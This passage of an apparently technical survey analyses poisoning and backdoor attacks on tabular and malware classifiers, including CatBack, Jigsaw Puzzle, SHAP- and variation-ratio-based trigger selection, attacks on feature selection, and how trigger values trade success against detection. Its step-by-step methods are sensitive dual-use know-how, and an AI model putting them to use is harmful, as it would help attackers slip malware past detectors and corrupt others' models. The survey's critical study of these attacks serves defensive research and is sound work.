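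Guedes-Ayala and colleagues tried to solve the full problem for ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a number and penalises large weights. The commercial solver Gurobi could find the best attack only for a single poisoned row with at most two numerical and two categorical features. It made slow progress with three poisoned rows, and did not get past its first step on tables of realistic size.

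They therefore devised a shortcut that first optimises the numerical columns by standard methods while keeping the categories fixed. Then, for each poisoned row, it uses the trained model's weights to create two versions, one with the highest-weighted category in every feature and one with the lowest. It keeps whichever moves the prediction further from the row's label, provided this increases the model's error, and retrains the model before moving to the next row. Finally, it optimises the numerical columns again.

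The gains over the earlier method, which left categories fixed, were real but small:

| Dataset | Features | Extra training error from the whole method | From better handling of numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 35 numerical, 19 categorical | 4.9% to 8.8% | 1.7% to 6.0% |
| Healthcare | 3 numerical, 38 categorical | 0.9% to 4.2% | 0.01% to 0.03% |

The ranges cover poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. The percentages are relative, so in the best case an error of 0.0136 rose to 0.0148. The last column comes from separate runs and is only a rough guide, but it suggests that nearly all of the gain on the healthcare data came from changing categories. With a weaker penalty on large weights, the gains on house prices rose to 22–36%. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues do not know how close their attacks are to optimal, and they did not test classifiers.

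Recent work on classifiers has not optimised attacks over categories. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attack eight datasets using only numerical columns. They removed store identifiers and promotion flags from a table of retail sales because values between two categories have no meaning. They kept scores from 1 to 10 but treated them as continuous, and they point out that the optimum of such a relaxed problem is an upper bound on what realistic rows could achieve. Their approximate attacks did considerable damage. On a spam dataset with 58 columns, for example, adding 5% poison cut accuracy by 26 percentage points. But even without categorical columns, it was difficult to prove that an attack was optimal.

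### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm needs no gradient. It starts with random candidates, such as lists of flags to switch on, and scores each one. It keeps the best, combines them in pairs, changes a few entries at random and repeats. Each flag in a candidate is always either on or off, so the result doesn't need rounding.

*Adversarial Samples on Android Malware Detection Systems for IoT Systems* (2019) describes such a search for evasion. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of permissions that, when added to a malicious app, makes a trained detector classify it as benign. The attacker can exclude impractical features before the search starts. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a backdoor attack on Android malware classifiers, is limited to features for which the attacker has working code to insert.

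Searching takes much more computation for poisoning than for evasion, because the attacker has to train a model on each poisoning candidate to score it properly, whereas an evasion candidate only needs to be sent to a finished model. A search with 50 candidates in each of 100 generations would take 5,000 training runs, or about three and a half days at a minute each. The attacker can save this time by scoring every candidate on a single model trained on clean data, but this favours patterns that already fool the clean model and does not measure how readily a victim's model would learn them.

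### Turning categories into numbers

*CatBack*, the attack by Tajalli and colleagues, replaces each categorical feature with a single number, so the attacker can use gradients on the whole table. The number depends on how common the category is. If a category appears c times and the most common category in the same feature appears c_max times, its code is

r = (c_max − c)/(c_max − 1).

Suppose that of 100 applicants, 60 rent, 30 own and 10 live with family:

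| Housing | Count | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 60 | 0/59 = 0 |
| Owns | 30 | 30/59 = 0.51 |
| With family | 10 | 50/59 = 0.85 |

The most common category always gets 0, and a category that appears only once gets 1. Two equally common categories would share a code, so the method adds a small offset to separate them. The offset is one unit in the decimal place after the first non-zero digit of the smallest gap between distinct codes. If a fourth housing type also appeared 30 times, the smallest gap would be 0.34 and the offset 0.01. The two tied types would get 0.51 and 0.52, in alphabetical order. A lookup table records which code belongs to which category, so the attacker can reverse the conversion.

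The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker converts the table and trains a surrogate neural network on it.
2. The attacker sets aside the rows that already belong to the target class and ranks the others by the probability that the network gives to that class. The attacker may keep only the highest-ranked rows, but the main experiments use all of them.
3. Starting from zero, gradient descent adjusts a list of shifts δ, with one number per feature, to minimise a loss over these rows.
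4. The attacker picks a random share of the training rows, adds δ to each, changes their labels to the target class and converts the codes back into categories.

The victim receives an ordinary-looking table and can encode it in any way. The loss in the third step, averaged over the rows, is

−log p + 0.1‖x̂ − m‖₁ + 0.1‖x̂ − m‖₂²,

where x̂ is the shifted row, p is the probability that the network gives to the target class for that row, and m lists the most common value of every feature. The first term makes the shifted rows look like the target class, and the other two keep them close to typical values. After each shift, the method clips any value outside its feature's observed range to the nearest end of the range and rounds each categorical code to the nearest valid one.

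Suppose the shift for housing is 0.62. A renter moves from 0 to 0.62, which is closer to 0.51 than to 0.85, so the housing value becomes "owns". An owner moves from 0.51 to 1.13, which the method clips to 0.85, or "with family". An applicant who already lives with family keeps that value. The same shift therefore produces different values in different rows, unlike an ordinary trigger.

This is still a relaxation followed by rounding, but each feature has only one number, so the result is always exactly one category. The ordering is arbitrary in another way, because neighbouring codes belong to categories that are about equally common but may be otherwise unrelated. For example, a shift from renting to living with family has to pass through owning. The codes still preserve most of the useful information. On the three datasets with categorical columns, models trained directly on the codes came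 within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy of models trained on one-hot columns.

Tajalli and colleagues say that the ‖x̂ − m‖₁ penalty limits the number of features that change. It does so only indirectly, because it measures the new row's distance from the most common values, not from the original row. If most applicants rent, leaving housing unchanged adds little to the penalty. If few applicants have exactly the most common income, shifting everyone's income towards that value can produce a smaller penalty than leaving incomes unchanged.

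*CatBack* also avoids the two-level problem. It optimises the trigger against a network already trained on clean data, without predicting what the victim's model will learn from the poisoned rows.

### How much does the optimisation add?

Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and four models: the neural networks TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, and XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of each training set and changed the labels of the poisoned rows. At 1%, most success rates were between 83% and 99% on Adult Census Income and Bank Marketing, and about 95% or higher on the other three datasets. Accuracy on clean data changed little.

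Only Adult and Bank Marketing are good tests of whether the method can handle categories. Two of the other datasets, card payments and simulated particle collisions (HIGGS), have no categorical columns. In the third, Forest Cover Type, the method treats each one-hot column as a separate feature, so it could give one patch of land two soil types. In the card data, 99.8% of payments are legitimate, so if the test included legitimate payments, a trigger with no effect would score close to 99.8% for the legitimate class.

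For comparison, Tajalli and colleagues tried two simpler triggers on numerical columns. One imitates the square patch from *BadNets* by setting about 8% of the features to random values within their normal range, which on Adult and Bank Marketing amounts to roughly one column. The other is Tabdoor, the attack by Pleiter and colleagues, in the version that sets the three most important features to their most common values. With 2% of the training set poisoned and class 1 as the target, the success rates were:

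| Dataset and trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: random values | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 99.98% |
| Adult: Tabdoor | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Adult: *CatBack* | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bank: random values | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Bank: Tabdoor | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| Bank: *CatBack* | 99.9% | 100% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

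On the other three datasets, all three triggers succeeded at least 93% of the time. *CatBack*'s large lead over Tabdoor on Adult is weak evidence that optimisation helps, because Tabdoor uses common values, which also appear in many genuine rows with the opposite label. Random values are a better baseline, and *CatBack* beat them on TabNet by 44 points with the Adult data and 15 with Bank Marketing, but by only 4 to 13 points on the other two networks.

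Optimising the trigger gained nothing on XGBoost, where a random trigger matched or beat *CatBack* on all five datasets. Gradient descent cannot run on XGBoost's trees, so Tajalli and colleagues optimised the trigger on TabNet and transferred it. The transferred trigger had success rates of 97% or more, but a random value in about one column also worked. XGBoost was also the only one of the four models for which the attacker did not know the victim's model type, which is more realistic when someone publishes a poisoned dataset.

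Even the gains on neural networks are hard to interpret. *CatBack* can shift every column, while the random trigger changes about one, so the two differ in size as well as in how the attacker chose them. The optimisation also aims to make a clean network choose the target class, but Tajalli and colleagues report no success rate for the trigger on an unpoisoned model. Some of the 97% on TabNet may therefore be evasion that needed no poisoning. To isolate the benefit of optimisation, researchers would have to compare optimised triggers with random ones that change the same number of columns, including categorical ones, and test both on clean models too.

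The optimised trigger also depends on the attacker having enough data. When the attacker had only 10% of the training data, the success rate on Bank Marketing fell from 88% to 52% for TabNet, from 99.9% to 61% for FT-Transformer, and from 97% to 83% for XGBoost. It barely fell on the three larger datasets.

Tajalli and colleagues uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, a Google service that automatically cleans a customer's data and chooses and trains a model. With 2% poison, the backdoor's success rate was 97% on Bank Marketing, 98% on Adult and 100% on the other three datasets, and the service gave no warning. Accuracy on clean rows fell by less than half a percentage point on two of the datasets and rose slightly on the other three. Tajalli and colleagues report no results for random trigger values on Vertex AI, so the test does not show that the attacker needed an optimised trigger.

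## Which features do attackers choose to alter?

Researchers disagree about which features make the best trigger. Some attacks alter the features with the most influence on the model's predictions, some alter those with the least, and others ignore influence and pick features whose values hardly vary. The choice matters most when the attacker can poison only a little of the data. In experiments by Pleiter and colleagues, almost any numerical feature worked as a trigger when 3% of the table was poisoned. When the attacker can alter only a few dozen records, features with rare values have given the best results against neural networks, though not against tree-based models.

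### Features with the most influence

Severi and colleagues argue that a trigger should use features that strongly influence the model's decisions, and they measure this influence by summing each feature's SHAP values over the whole dataset. Their LargeAbsSHAP score drops the signs before summing, which shows how much the feature matters in either direction. Their LargeSHAP score keeps the signs, so a large negative total means that the feature mostly pushes programs towards "harmless", the class the attacker wants.

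The SHAP values below, invented for illustration, come from a malware detector with three features:

| Program | Entropy of the code | Digital signature | Number of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Harmless 2 | −1.3 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Malicious 1 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Malicious 2 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| **LargeAbsSHAP** | 5.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| **LargeSHAP** | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

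LargeAbsSHAP selects entropy, while LargeSHAP selects the digital signature. Entropy has the most influence on individual predictions, but it shifts the scores of harmless and malicious programs in opposite directions, so the signed total that LargeSHAP uses is close to zero. If a model only adds up separate feature effects, and the SHAP values compare each program with the average of the same dataset, every signed total is exactly zero. LargeSHAP is therefore informative only if the features interact or the baseline comes from other data.

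Attackers use LargeAbsSHAP to find weak spots in the decision boundary. They take the most important features one by one and give each a value that is rare or only weakly associated with either class, so the poisoned files have little evidence from genuine files to outweigh. LargeSHAP is used in a greedy method that hides the trigger among harmless programs. At each step, the attacker picks the feature that pushes the classifier most strongly towards "harmless" and a common value that does the same, discards every program without that value, and sums the SHAP values again for the remaining programs. Genuine programs share the resulting combination, which makes the poisoned ones harder to detect.

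Neither method of choosing features was best on every model. With 1% of the EMBER training files poisoned and an eight-feature trigger, an attack using LargeAbsSHAP cut the accuracy of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, to 2.8% on malware containing the trigger, while the greedy method cut it to 23.7%. On a neural network with a 32-feature trigger, the greedy method cut accuracy to 5.1% and LargeAbsSHAP cut it to 20.4%. The network was harder to poison overall, and enlarging the trigger helped more than poisoning more files. Doubling the number of poisoned files lowered accuracy under the greedy method from 5.1% to 4.5%, while doubling the trigger to 64 features lowered it to 1.8%.

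### Features with the least influence

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion using loan data. It studied federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their records. Each party trains on its own data and sends its model changes to a server, which averages them. In the attack, several malicious parties each plant one part of a trigger, and the complete trigger appears only at test time.

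The loan table had 91 features and nine possible outcomes. Xie and colleagues ranked the features by their weights in a simple tree-shaped model, then ran the attack with six low-ranked features as the trigger and again with six high-ranked ones. The low-ranked trigger still had a success rate of 85.72% twenty rounds of training after the attack, compared with 0% for the high-ranked trigger.

They explain this by analogy with images, where a trigger in the middle of the picture covers the main object. The model uses those pixels for its ordinary task, so a backdoor there is harder to plant and later training erases it sooner. The same may be true of important columns in a table, while unimportant columns have few other uses that would interfere with a backdoor. After the poisoning, the importance scores of the six low-ranked features rose from 8 or less to between 28 and 82, on a scale of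 0 to 100.

This comparison uses only one pair of triggers. It also measures how long a backdoor lasts while honest parties keep training on clean data, but a lender that trains once on a poisoned table does no later training that could weaken the backdoor. The malicious parties could also do more than poison data, and on the loan table they multiplied the changes they sent to the server by 30 so that averaging would not dilute them.

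### Features with rare values

Tian and colleagues argue that influence is the wrong thing to look for, because a trigger works best where genuine programs of either class are rare. They therefore look for features that have the same value in nearly every program, which leaves the other values almost empty. Their measure is the variation ratio,

VR = 1 − f_m/N,

where N is the number of programs and f_m is the number that have the feature's most common value. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 apps have flag A on and 4,000 have flag B on. The ratio is 1 − 9,900/10,000 = 0.01 for flag A and 1 − 6,000/10,000 = 0.4 for flag B, so the attacker picks flag A. For a count or measurement, the attacker first divides the range into five segments and treats each segment as a single value. The trigger consists of the features with the lowest ratios, each set to a value from its emptiest segment. The calculation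 needs a sample of data but no model.

The four-feature EMBER trigger that cut a neural network's accuracy to 0.22% with 30 poisoned files was of this kind. With the same number of files and features, three triggers from Severi's methods left the network recognising 49% to 60% of triggered malware. Part of this gap comes from the rarer values that the variation-ratio method chose, since it did better than the other methods even when all of them used the same features.

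Flags allow a fairer comparison of features because each flag has only one rare setting. One of Severi's methods picks flags by LargeAbsSHAP and gives each its rarer setting, so it differs from the variation-ratio method only in which flags it picks. With four flags and 1,000 poisoned Android apps (1% of the harmless class), the network detected 29% of malware carrying the LargeAbsSHAP trigger but only 1.4% of malware carrying the variation-ratio trigger.

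The advantage of low-variation features did not carry over to tree-based models. Tian and colleagues designed the trigger on a neural network and used it against LightGBM and against a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) trained on PDF files, and these features did no better than the alternatives. The researchers attribute this to the way trees build if-then rules.

### Features that protect one malware family

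All of these triggers are meant to let through any malware that carries them. *Jigsaw Puzzle* describes a backdoor that works only for the attacker's own malware family, since malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's. Such a backdoor also changes the model's behaviour on fewer inputs, which makes it harder to detect.

The trigger is a set of flags to switch on, written as a list m with a 1 for each chosen flag and a 0 for every other. The attacker chooses m to minimise

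λ₁ℓ(own family → harmless) + λ₂ℓ(other malware → malicious) + λ₃ℓ(harmless apps → harmless) + λ₄‖m‖₁.

Each ℓ is the loss on apps of that kind when they carry the trigger, measured against the class the attacker wants, which is shown after the arrow. The last term keeps the number of flags small. The main experiments set λ₁ to 5, λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, and λ₄ to 0.001, which gave protecting the attacker's malware family more weight than leaving other malware exposed.

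This is another two-level problem, because the trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other. The attacker improves the trigger against a surrogate model, retrains the surrogate on harmless apps that carry the new trigger (a step that *CatBack* lacks), and repeats both steps for up to 200 rounds. The attacker then discards the surrogate and adds the trigger to randomly chosen harmless apps, which keep their correct labels.

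The method relies on features that a family's apps already share. The trigger should complete this shared pattern, so that the model predicts "harmless" only when both are present. In tests on 149,534 Android apps, with 10,000 flags and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the success rate was between 74% and 98% for ten target families, and between 9% and 66% for all other malware carrying the same trigger. Five of the ten show the range:

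| Target family | Apps in family | Flags in trigger | Success on the family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Cussul and Tencentprotect have few distinctive features. A simple logistic regression separated them from other malware less accurately than it separated Mobisec and Leadbolt, so a trigger that protected them also protected many other families. Airpush apps, by contrast, carry many features typical of malware, which a small trigger could not outweigh. Doubling λ₁ and λ₂ raised the success rate on Airpush to 90.8%, but also raised it on other malware to 42.3%.

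An attacker with less data could still choose useful features for some families. With 10% of the training set, the success rate was 95% for Mobisec and 75% for Leadbolt, but only 49% for Tencentprotect.

### Does importance matter?

Pleiter and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether attackers should prefer important or unimportant features. They ranked the features by averaging importance scores from five classifiers trained on clean data. They then built out-of-range triggers from each numerical feature in turn and tested them on three neural networks at several poisoning rates. They used datasets on forest cover, particle collisions and loans, along with a sky survey and a synthetic table.

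At a poisoning rate of 3%, even the least effective feature gave a success rate close to 100% in all but one case. At lower rates, however, some features needed at least twenty times as much poison as others.

A feature's importance did not reliably predict how well it worked as a trigger. On the particle data, more important features made better triggers. On the loan data, two of the three networks often learned triggers more easily on less important features, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. There was no clear relationship in the forest and sky data.

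A feature's distribution also affected the results. Features with values bunched in a tall, narrow peak made good triggers, while those with values spread evenly over their range made poor ones. Standardisation may explain part of this, because the networks receive each value as its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A value that exceeds the maximum by 10% of the range is only about 2.1 standard deviations from the mean if the feature is evenly spread, but about 5 if it is bell-shaped and has 100,000 rows. The poisoned rows are therefore much further from the genuine ones when the feature is bell-shaped, which fits Tian's argument about sparse regions.

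The synthetic table's ten features had similar distributions and differed only in importance, meaning how much they helped to predict the label. The success rate clearly rose with importance. This suggests that importance can help when everything else is equal, but that differences in distribution often hide the effect in real tables. It also weakens the case for altering unimportant features. Xie and colleagues' two groups of six real loan columns probably differ in distribution as well as importance, so the gap they found may not come from importance alone.

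Pleiter and colleagues also tested triggers of one, two and three features, using the three most important columns. Larger triggers needed slightly less poison, but above a poisoning rate of 0.5% the extra features usually made little difference. In the malware experiments, by contrast, larger triggers often helped a great deal. A single out-of-range number is already unique in its column, so a second feature adds little, but a rare trigger made of flags usually needs several of them. Another difference is that Pleiter's attacker could change labels, while the malware attackers could not.

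### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

A trigger made of influential features may change the predictions of an unpoisoned model. Suppose a lender's unpoisoned model rejects 100 applicants, but approves 60 of them after an attacker writes the trigger values into their rows. If a poisoned model approves 90 of the same altered rows, the attack success rate is 90%, but 60 of those approvals required no poisoning.

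Tian and colleagues object that Severi's triggers resemble evasion attacks. Severi's group excluded malware that a clean model already missed, but their measure still counts malware that escapes detection because of the trigger's own values rather than the poisoning.

The remedy is to add the same trigger to the same test inputs and run them through a clean model as well. Tian and colleagues did this for every method they compared. The table gives the share of triggered Android malware that a neural network recognised, with triggers of 16 flags:

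| How the attacker chose the flags | No poisoning | 10 apps poisoned | 1,000 apps poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy method with LargeSHAP | 8.6% | 14.8% | 2.8% |
| LargeAbsSHAP, values that favour neither class | 24.4% | 17.6% | 4.3% |
| LargeAbsSHAP, rarest values | 63.6% | 55.1% | 3.1% |
| Lowest variation ratio | 100% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Poisoning accounts for much more of some triggers' success than others', although all four appear powerful after 1,000 poisoned apps. The greedy trigger hid more than 91% of the malware from a clean network, so poisoning added less than six percentage points. With ten poisoned apps, the network recognised more of this malware than it had without poisoning. The variation-ratio trigger had no effect on the clean network, so virtually all of its success came from the backdoor.

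The control also changes the comparison between Severi's two scores. On EMBER, with 16 features and 1% of the training set poisoned, Severi and colleagues reported that a neural network recognised 11% of malware carrying the greedy trigger and 37% of malware carrying a LargeAbsSHAP trigger. When Tian and colleagues rebuilt both triggers and tested them on a clean network, it recognised 19% of the malware with the greedy trigger and 100% with the LargeAbsSHAP one. The two groups trained separate networks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that poisoning contributed about 8 percentage points to the greedy attack and 63 to the other. The LargeAbsSHAP result also shows that altering influential features doesn't always fool a clean model, since the outcome depends on the values the attacker gives them.

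The problem extends beyond malware. Pleiter and colleagues found that on the particle data, setting the three most important features to their most common values made a clean model predict the target class in most cases. An extreme value in an important column of their synthetic table could also move a clean model's prediction. Attack success may therefore rise with feature importance partly because of evasion.

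When a dataset has more than two classes, the predicted class can partly show whether a trigger works because of the poisoning or because its values alone change the prediction. In the forest data, high elevation values made a clean model predict class 6 but made a backdoored model predict class 4, the attacker's target. The predictions of class 4 must therefore have come from the poisoning. With only two classes, any successful evasion produces the attacker's class, so only a test on a clean model can separate the two effects.

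*Jigsaw Puzzle* also reports results that partly test whether its triggers work through ordinary evasion. The Leadbolt trigger worked on 92.7% of the target family but only 8.7% of other malware, so its flags do not make malware in general look harmless, though they could still make Leadbolt apps look harmless. The Cussul trigger worked on 66% of other malware, so ordinary evasion could explain more of its success.

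### Attacking the defender's choice of features

Defenders choose features too. The builders of a malware detector may start with thousands or millions of features and often keep only those that seem useful. They base this selection on the training data, so an attacker who poisons the data can influence which features they keep.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three common methods that select features by fitting a linear model. Each method minimises

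(1/n) Σ ½(f(x) − y)² + λΩ(w),

where f(x) is the model's output, y is the label, w is the list of weights and Ω is a penalty on large weights. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so drops those features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squares, which shrinks the weights but rarely removes any. The elastic net mixes the two penalties. If the defender wants a fixed number of features, the ones with the largest absolute weights stay.

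The attack adjusts one poisoned row at a time, using gradient steps to raise the fitted model's error on clean data. For discrete columns, Xiao and colleagues describe a search that tries changing the features with the largest gradients one at a time and keeps the change that raises that error the most.

One test of the attack used PDF files, with 114 features that count how often particular keywords appear. Each training set had 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned rows, or 20% of the enlarged set, raised LASSO's classification error from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random rows and flipping their labels did much less damage. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had a separate sample of similar files instead of the training set.

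The selected features changed at much lower rates. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared the features chosen before and after poisoning with a stability index,

I = (rd − k²)/(k(d − k)),

where d is the total number of features, k is the number selected each time and r is the number that appear in both selections. Two random selections of 30 features out of 114 share about 7.9 on average, which gives an index of 0. Identical selections give 1, and an overlap of 15 gives 0.32. For LASSO, the index fell almost to 0 with less than 5% poison, or about 15 rows. The selection then had little more in common with the original than a random choice would. Ridge regression held up better, perhaps because it spreads its weights over more features and so depends less on any single row.

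Xiao and colleagues' experiment shows that an attacker can disrupt feature selection, but it does not support their conclusion that the attacker can control it almost completely. Making the selection nearly random is easier than making it include particular features. The training sets were also small, and they do not establish how the results depend on the number of rows per feature.

Tian and colleagues came closer to controlling which features were selected. They used the full Drebin feature list, which had more than 2.3 million flags in their collection. An attacker can add a new flag to this list, for example by giving an app a network address that no other app contains. No genuine app has the new flag, so it is as rare as a trigger can be. But a defender who selects features with a LASSO-type penalty may discard it before training the final model, and in most of their tests only some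 of the new flags were kept.

They improved the survival rate by putting different parts of the trigger in different apps. They poisoned 300 atypical harmless apps, giving some eight of the 16 new flags and the rest all 16. The selection kept 14 of the flags, and the final model recognised only 0.3% of triggered malware. When they instead chose harmless apps that resembled the target malware, an average of seven flags survived and the model recognised 26%.

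## Which values and which records do attackers choose?

After choosing the features for a trigger, an attacker must choose a value for each feature and the training records to put the trigger in. Either choice can determine whether the attack works. In a 2026 experiment on Windows programs, a trigger made of rare values succeeded about 16% of the time when the attacker planted it in random harmless files, and 99% of the time in harmless files that resembled malware.

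### Three ways to score a value

Severi and colleagues give the attacker three rules for picking a feature's value. Under MinPopulation, the attacker picks the rarest value, which is the v with the smallest c_v, where c_v is the number of programs in which the feature has the value v.

CountSHAP does nearly the opposite. It looks for a value that many programs share and that pushes the model towards "harmless", by choosing the v that minimises

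α/c_v + β Σ S.

The sum runs over the SHAP values S that the feature has in every program with the value v. The constants α and β set the weight of the two parts, and Severi's group used 1 for both. CountAbsSHAP drops the signs and minimises

α/c_v + β Σ |S|,

so it prefers values that tell the model little about either class.

In this invented example, the feature is a program's number of sections:

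| Sections | Programs | Sum of SHAP values | Sum of absolute SHAP values | CountSHAP score | CountAbsSHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | −20 | 22 | −19.98 | 22.02 |
| 6 | 10 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

MinPopulation picks 12, CountSHAP picks 4 and CountAbsSHAP picks 6.

Severi's group meant CountAbsSHAP as a compromise between rare values, which give the attacker more leverage, and common ones, which are harder to notice. But the formula strongly favours rare values because it adds up SHAP values instead of averaging them. Suppose c programs share a value, and each has the same absolute SHAP value a for it. The score is then 1/c + ac, which is smallest when c = 1/√a. If a is 0.01, the ideal value is one that ten programs share, out of 600,000 in the EMBER training set. For the ideal value to be one that 10,000 programs share, a would have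 to be 0.00000001.

### A rare value can have common neighbours

MinPopulation counts exact matches, which suits categories better than numbers. A model treats 6 as close to 5 and 7, so a value that almost no program has may still be close to values that many programs have. Tian and colleagues give two examples from EMBER. For the number of empty sections in a file, MinPopulation picked 6, while their own method, which first finds the fifth of the range with the fewest programs, picked 17. For the number of references to the Windows registry, MinPopulation picked 77 and their method picked 874. They say their triggers were stronger than others that used the same features because the values came from these sparser regions.

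The same pattern appears in ordinary tables. Pleiter and colleagues set the three most important features to their minimum, maximum, mean, median or most common value, and compared how much poison each choice needed. The minimum worked best, followed by the maximum. With the minimum, attack success rates came close to 100% at poisoning rates of 0.4% or less, except for one network on the sky survey. The median and the most common value needed poisoning rates of up to 3% in most cases, and the mean did worst.

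The mean is often a value that no row contains, such as the average of 2.5 open loans among the six applicants in the lender's table. But 2.5 lies between the ordinary values 2 and 3, so the model has little room to treat it differently from them. A decision tree needs two tests to isolate a value in the middle of a range ("more than 2" and "less than 3"), whereas one test can isolate an extreme value.

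For their main attack, Pleiter's group still used the most common values, which are harder to spot. They first checked that no clean row had all three values at once. Each value alone was ordinary, so the model had to learn the combination, and they suggest that this is why the attack needed more poisoned data.

### Building a trigger from values that occur together

Combined, the greedy method of Severi and colleagues, builds its trigger from values that occur together in real programs. The table below uses invented data to show each program's value for three features, with the SHAP value in brackets.

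| Program | Signed | Sections | Debugging data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | yes (−0.9) | 5 (−0.4) | yes (−0.1) |
| Harmless 2 | yes (−0.8) | 5 (−0.3) | no (+0.1) |
| Harmless 3 | yes (−0.8) | 3 (+0.1) | no (+0.1) |
| Harmless 4 | no (+0.3) | 4 (−0.8) | yes (−0.2) |
| Harmless 5 | no (+0.2) | 4 (−0.7) | yes (−0.2) |
| Malicious 1 | no (+0.5) | 3 (+0.6) | no (+0.3) |
| Malicious 2 | no (+0.4) | 3 (+0.7) | no (+0.2) |
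| **Sum** | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

To build a trigger of two features, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. "Signed" has the most negative sum, so it becomes the first feature.
2. CountSHAP gives "yes" a score of 1/3 − 2.5 = −2.17 and "no" a score of 1/4 + 1.4 = 1.65. The attacker takes "yes".
3. The attacker discards the four unsigned programs and adds up the SHAP values again for the three that are left. The sums are now −0.6 for sections and +0.1 for debugging data, so sections becomes the second feature.
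4. Among the signed programs, 5 sections scores 1/2 − 0.7 = −0.2 and 3 sections scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The attacker takes 5.

The trigger is a signed program with five sections, and two harmless programs already match it. Using CountSHAP on the whole table to choose the number of sections would have given four, but no signed program in the table has four sections. The greedy method can't choose a combination that no real program has, because at least one real program remains after every round.

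The trigger may still be impossible to apply to some malware. For example, an attacker can enlarge a file without breaking it but usually can't shrink it. Severi's group suggest artificially raising the SHAP scores of values that are hard to apply so that the search avoids them.

### What these triggers achieve without file constraints

Severi and colleagues first tested their least restricted attacker, who could choose feature values without ensuring that a working program could have them. One attack set 8 of the 2,351 features to values chosen with CountAbsSHAP in 6,000 of the 600,000 training files, which cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware to below 3%. With 1,500 poisoned files, that accuracy was still below 50%. Accuracy on clean files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false positives rose by a similarly small amount.

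Trigger size mattered more against the neural network, where a greedy trigger of 128 features lowered accuracy on triggered malware to 0.75%. Much of this drop may be evasion, because a large greedy trigger copies a good part of a harmless program's profile into the malware. Evasion also explained much of the effect of the smaller greedy triggers that Tian and colleagues tried on a clean network.

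When Severi's group put a trigger with independently chosen values into harmless files, a clean neural network often misclassified nearly all of them as malicious. The greedy trigger changed accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3%. A company that ran new files through its existing network before retraining would therefore see many false alarms from the first kind of trigger and almost none from the second.

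The attacker did not need full access to the victim's model or training data. A 16-feature trigger, chosen greedily using a neural network, lowered LightGBM's accuracy on malware containing the trigger by about 82 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate. In a separate test, the attacker knew that the victim used LightGBM but had only 20% of the training data. The result was within about four percentage points of the result with all of the data.

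### Strength and concealment

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing values by fixing the trigger features and varying only their values. They trained LightGBM on a fifth of the labelled training files in EMBER 2018 and in the 64-bit Windows part of EMBER2024. The triggers had 17 features for EMBER 2018 and 19 for EMBER2024, and the poisoning rate was 1%.

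They tested Severi's MinPopulation, CountAbsSHAP and Combined along with five rules of their own:

- LowSignedSHAP takes values that push the model towards "harmless".
- FreqBoundedSigned does the same but accepts only values within a set range of frequencies.
- Quantile95 takes the value at the 95th percentile of each feature.
- CorrCountAbsSHAP takes values with small absolute SHAP values that also tend to occur together.
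- BenignPrototype copies values from typical harmless programs.

For each rule, they measured the success rate and the poison recall, which is the share of poisoned files that a defence finds. The defence in the table is Isolation Forest, a program that looks for unusual rows. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the poison recall, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Rule for values | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files |
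|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 78 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 16 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| CountAbsSHAP | 70 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 15 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| LowSignedSHAP | 75 / 99 | 89 / 99 | 17 / 99 | 93 / 99 |
| FreqBoundedSigned | 61 / 89 | 95 / 90 | 15 / 84 | 96 / 79 |
| Quantile95 | 46 / 26 | 94 / 6 | 10 / 23 | 93 / 29 |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 29 / 4 | 79 / 1 | 11 / 3 | 99 / 10 |
| Combined (greedy) | 47 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 72 / 3 |
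| BenignPrototype | 6 / 0 | 43 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 67 / 0 |

An attacker who poisons random files has to give up much of the attack's success rate to stay hidden. MinPopulation succeeded 78% of the time on the 2018 data, but Isolation Forest found every poisoned file. CountAbsSHAP was just as easy to detect, which fits its preference for rare values. The greedy trigger went almost undetected but succeeded only 47% of the time.

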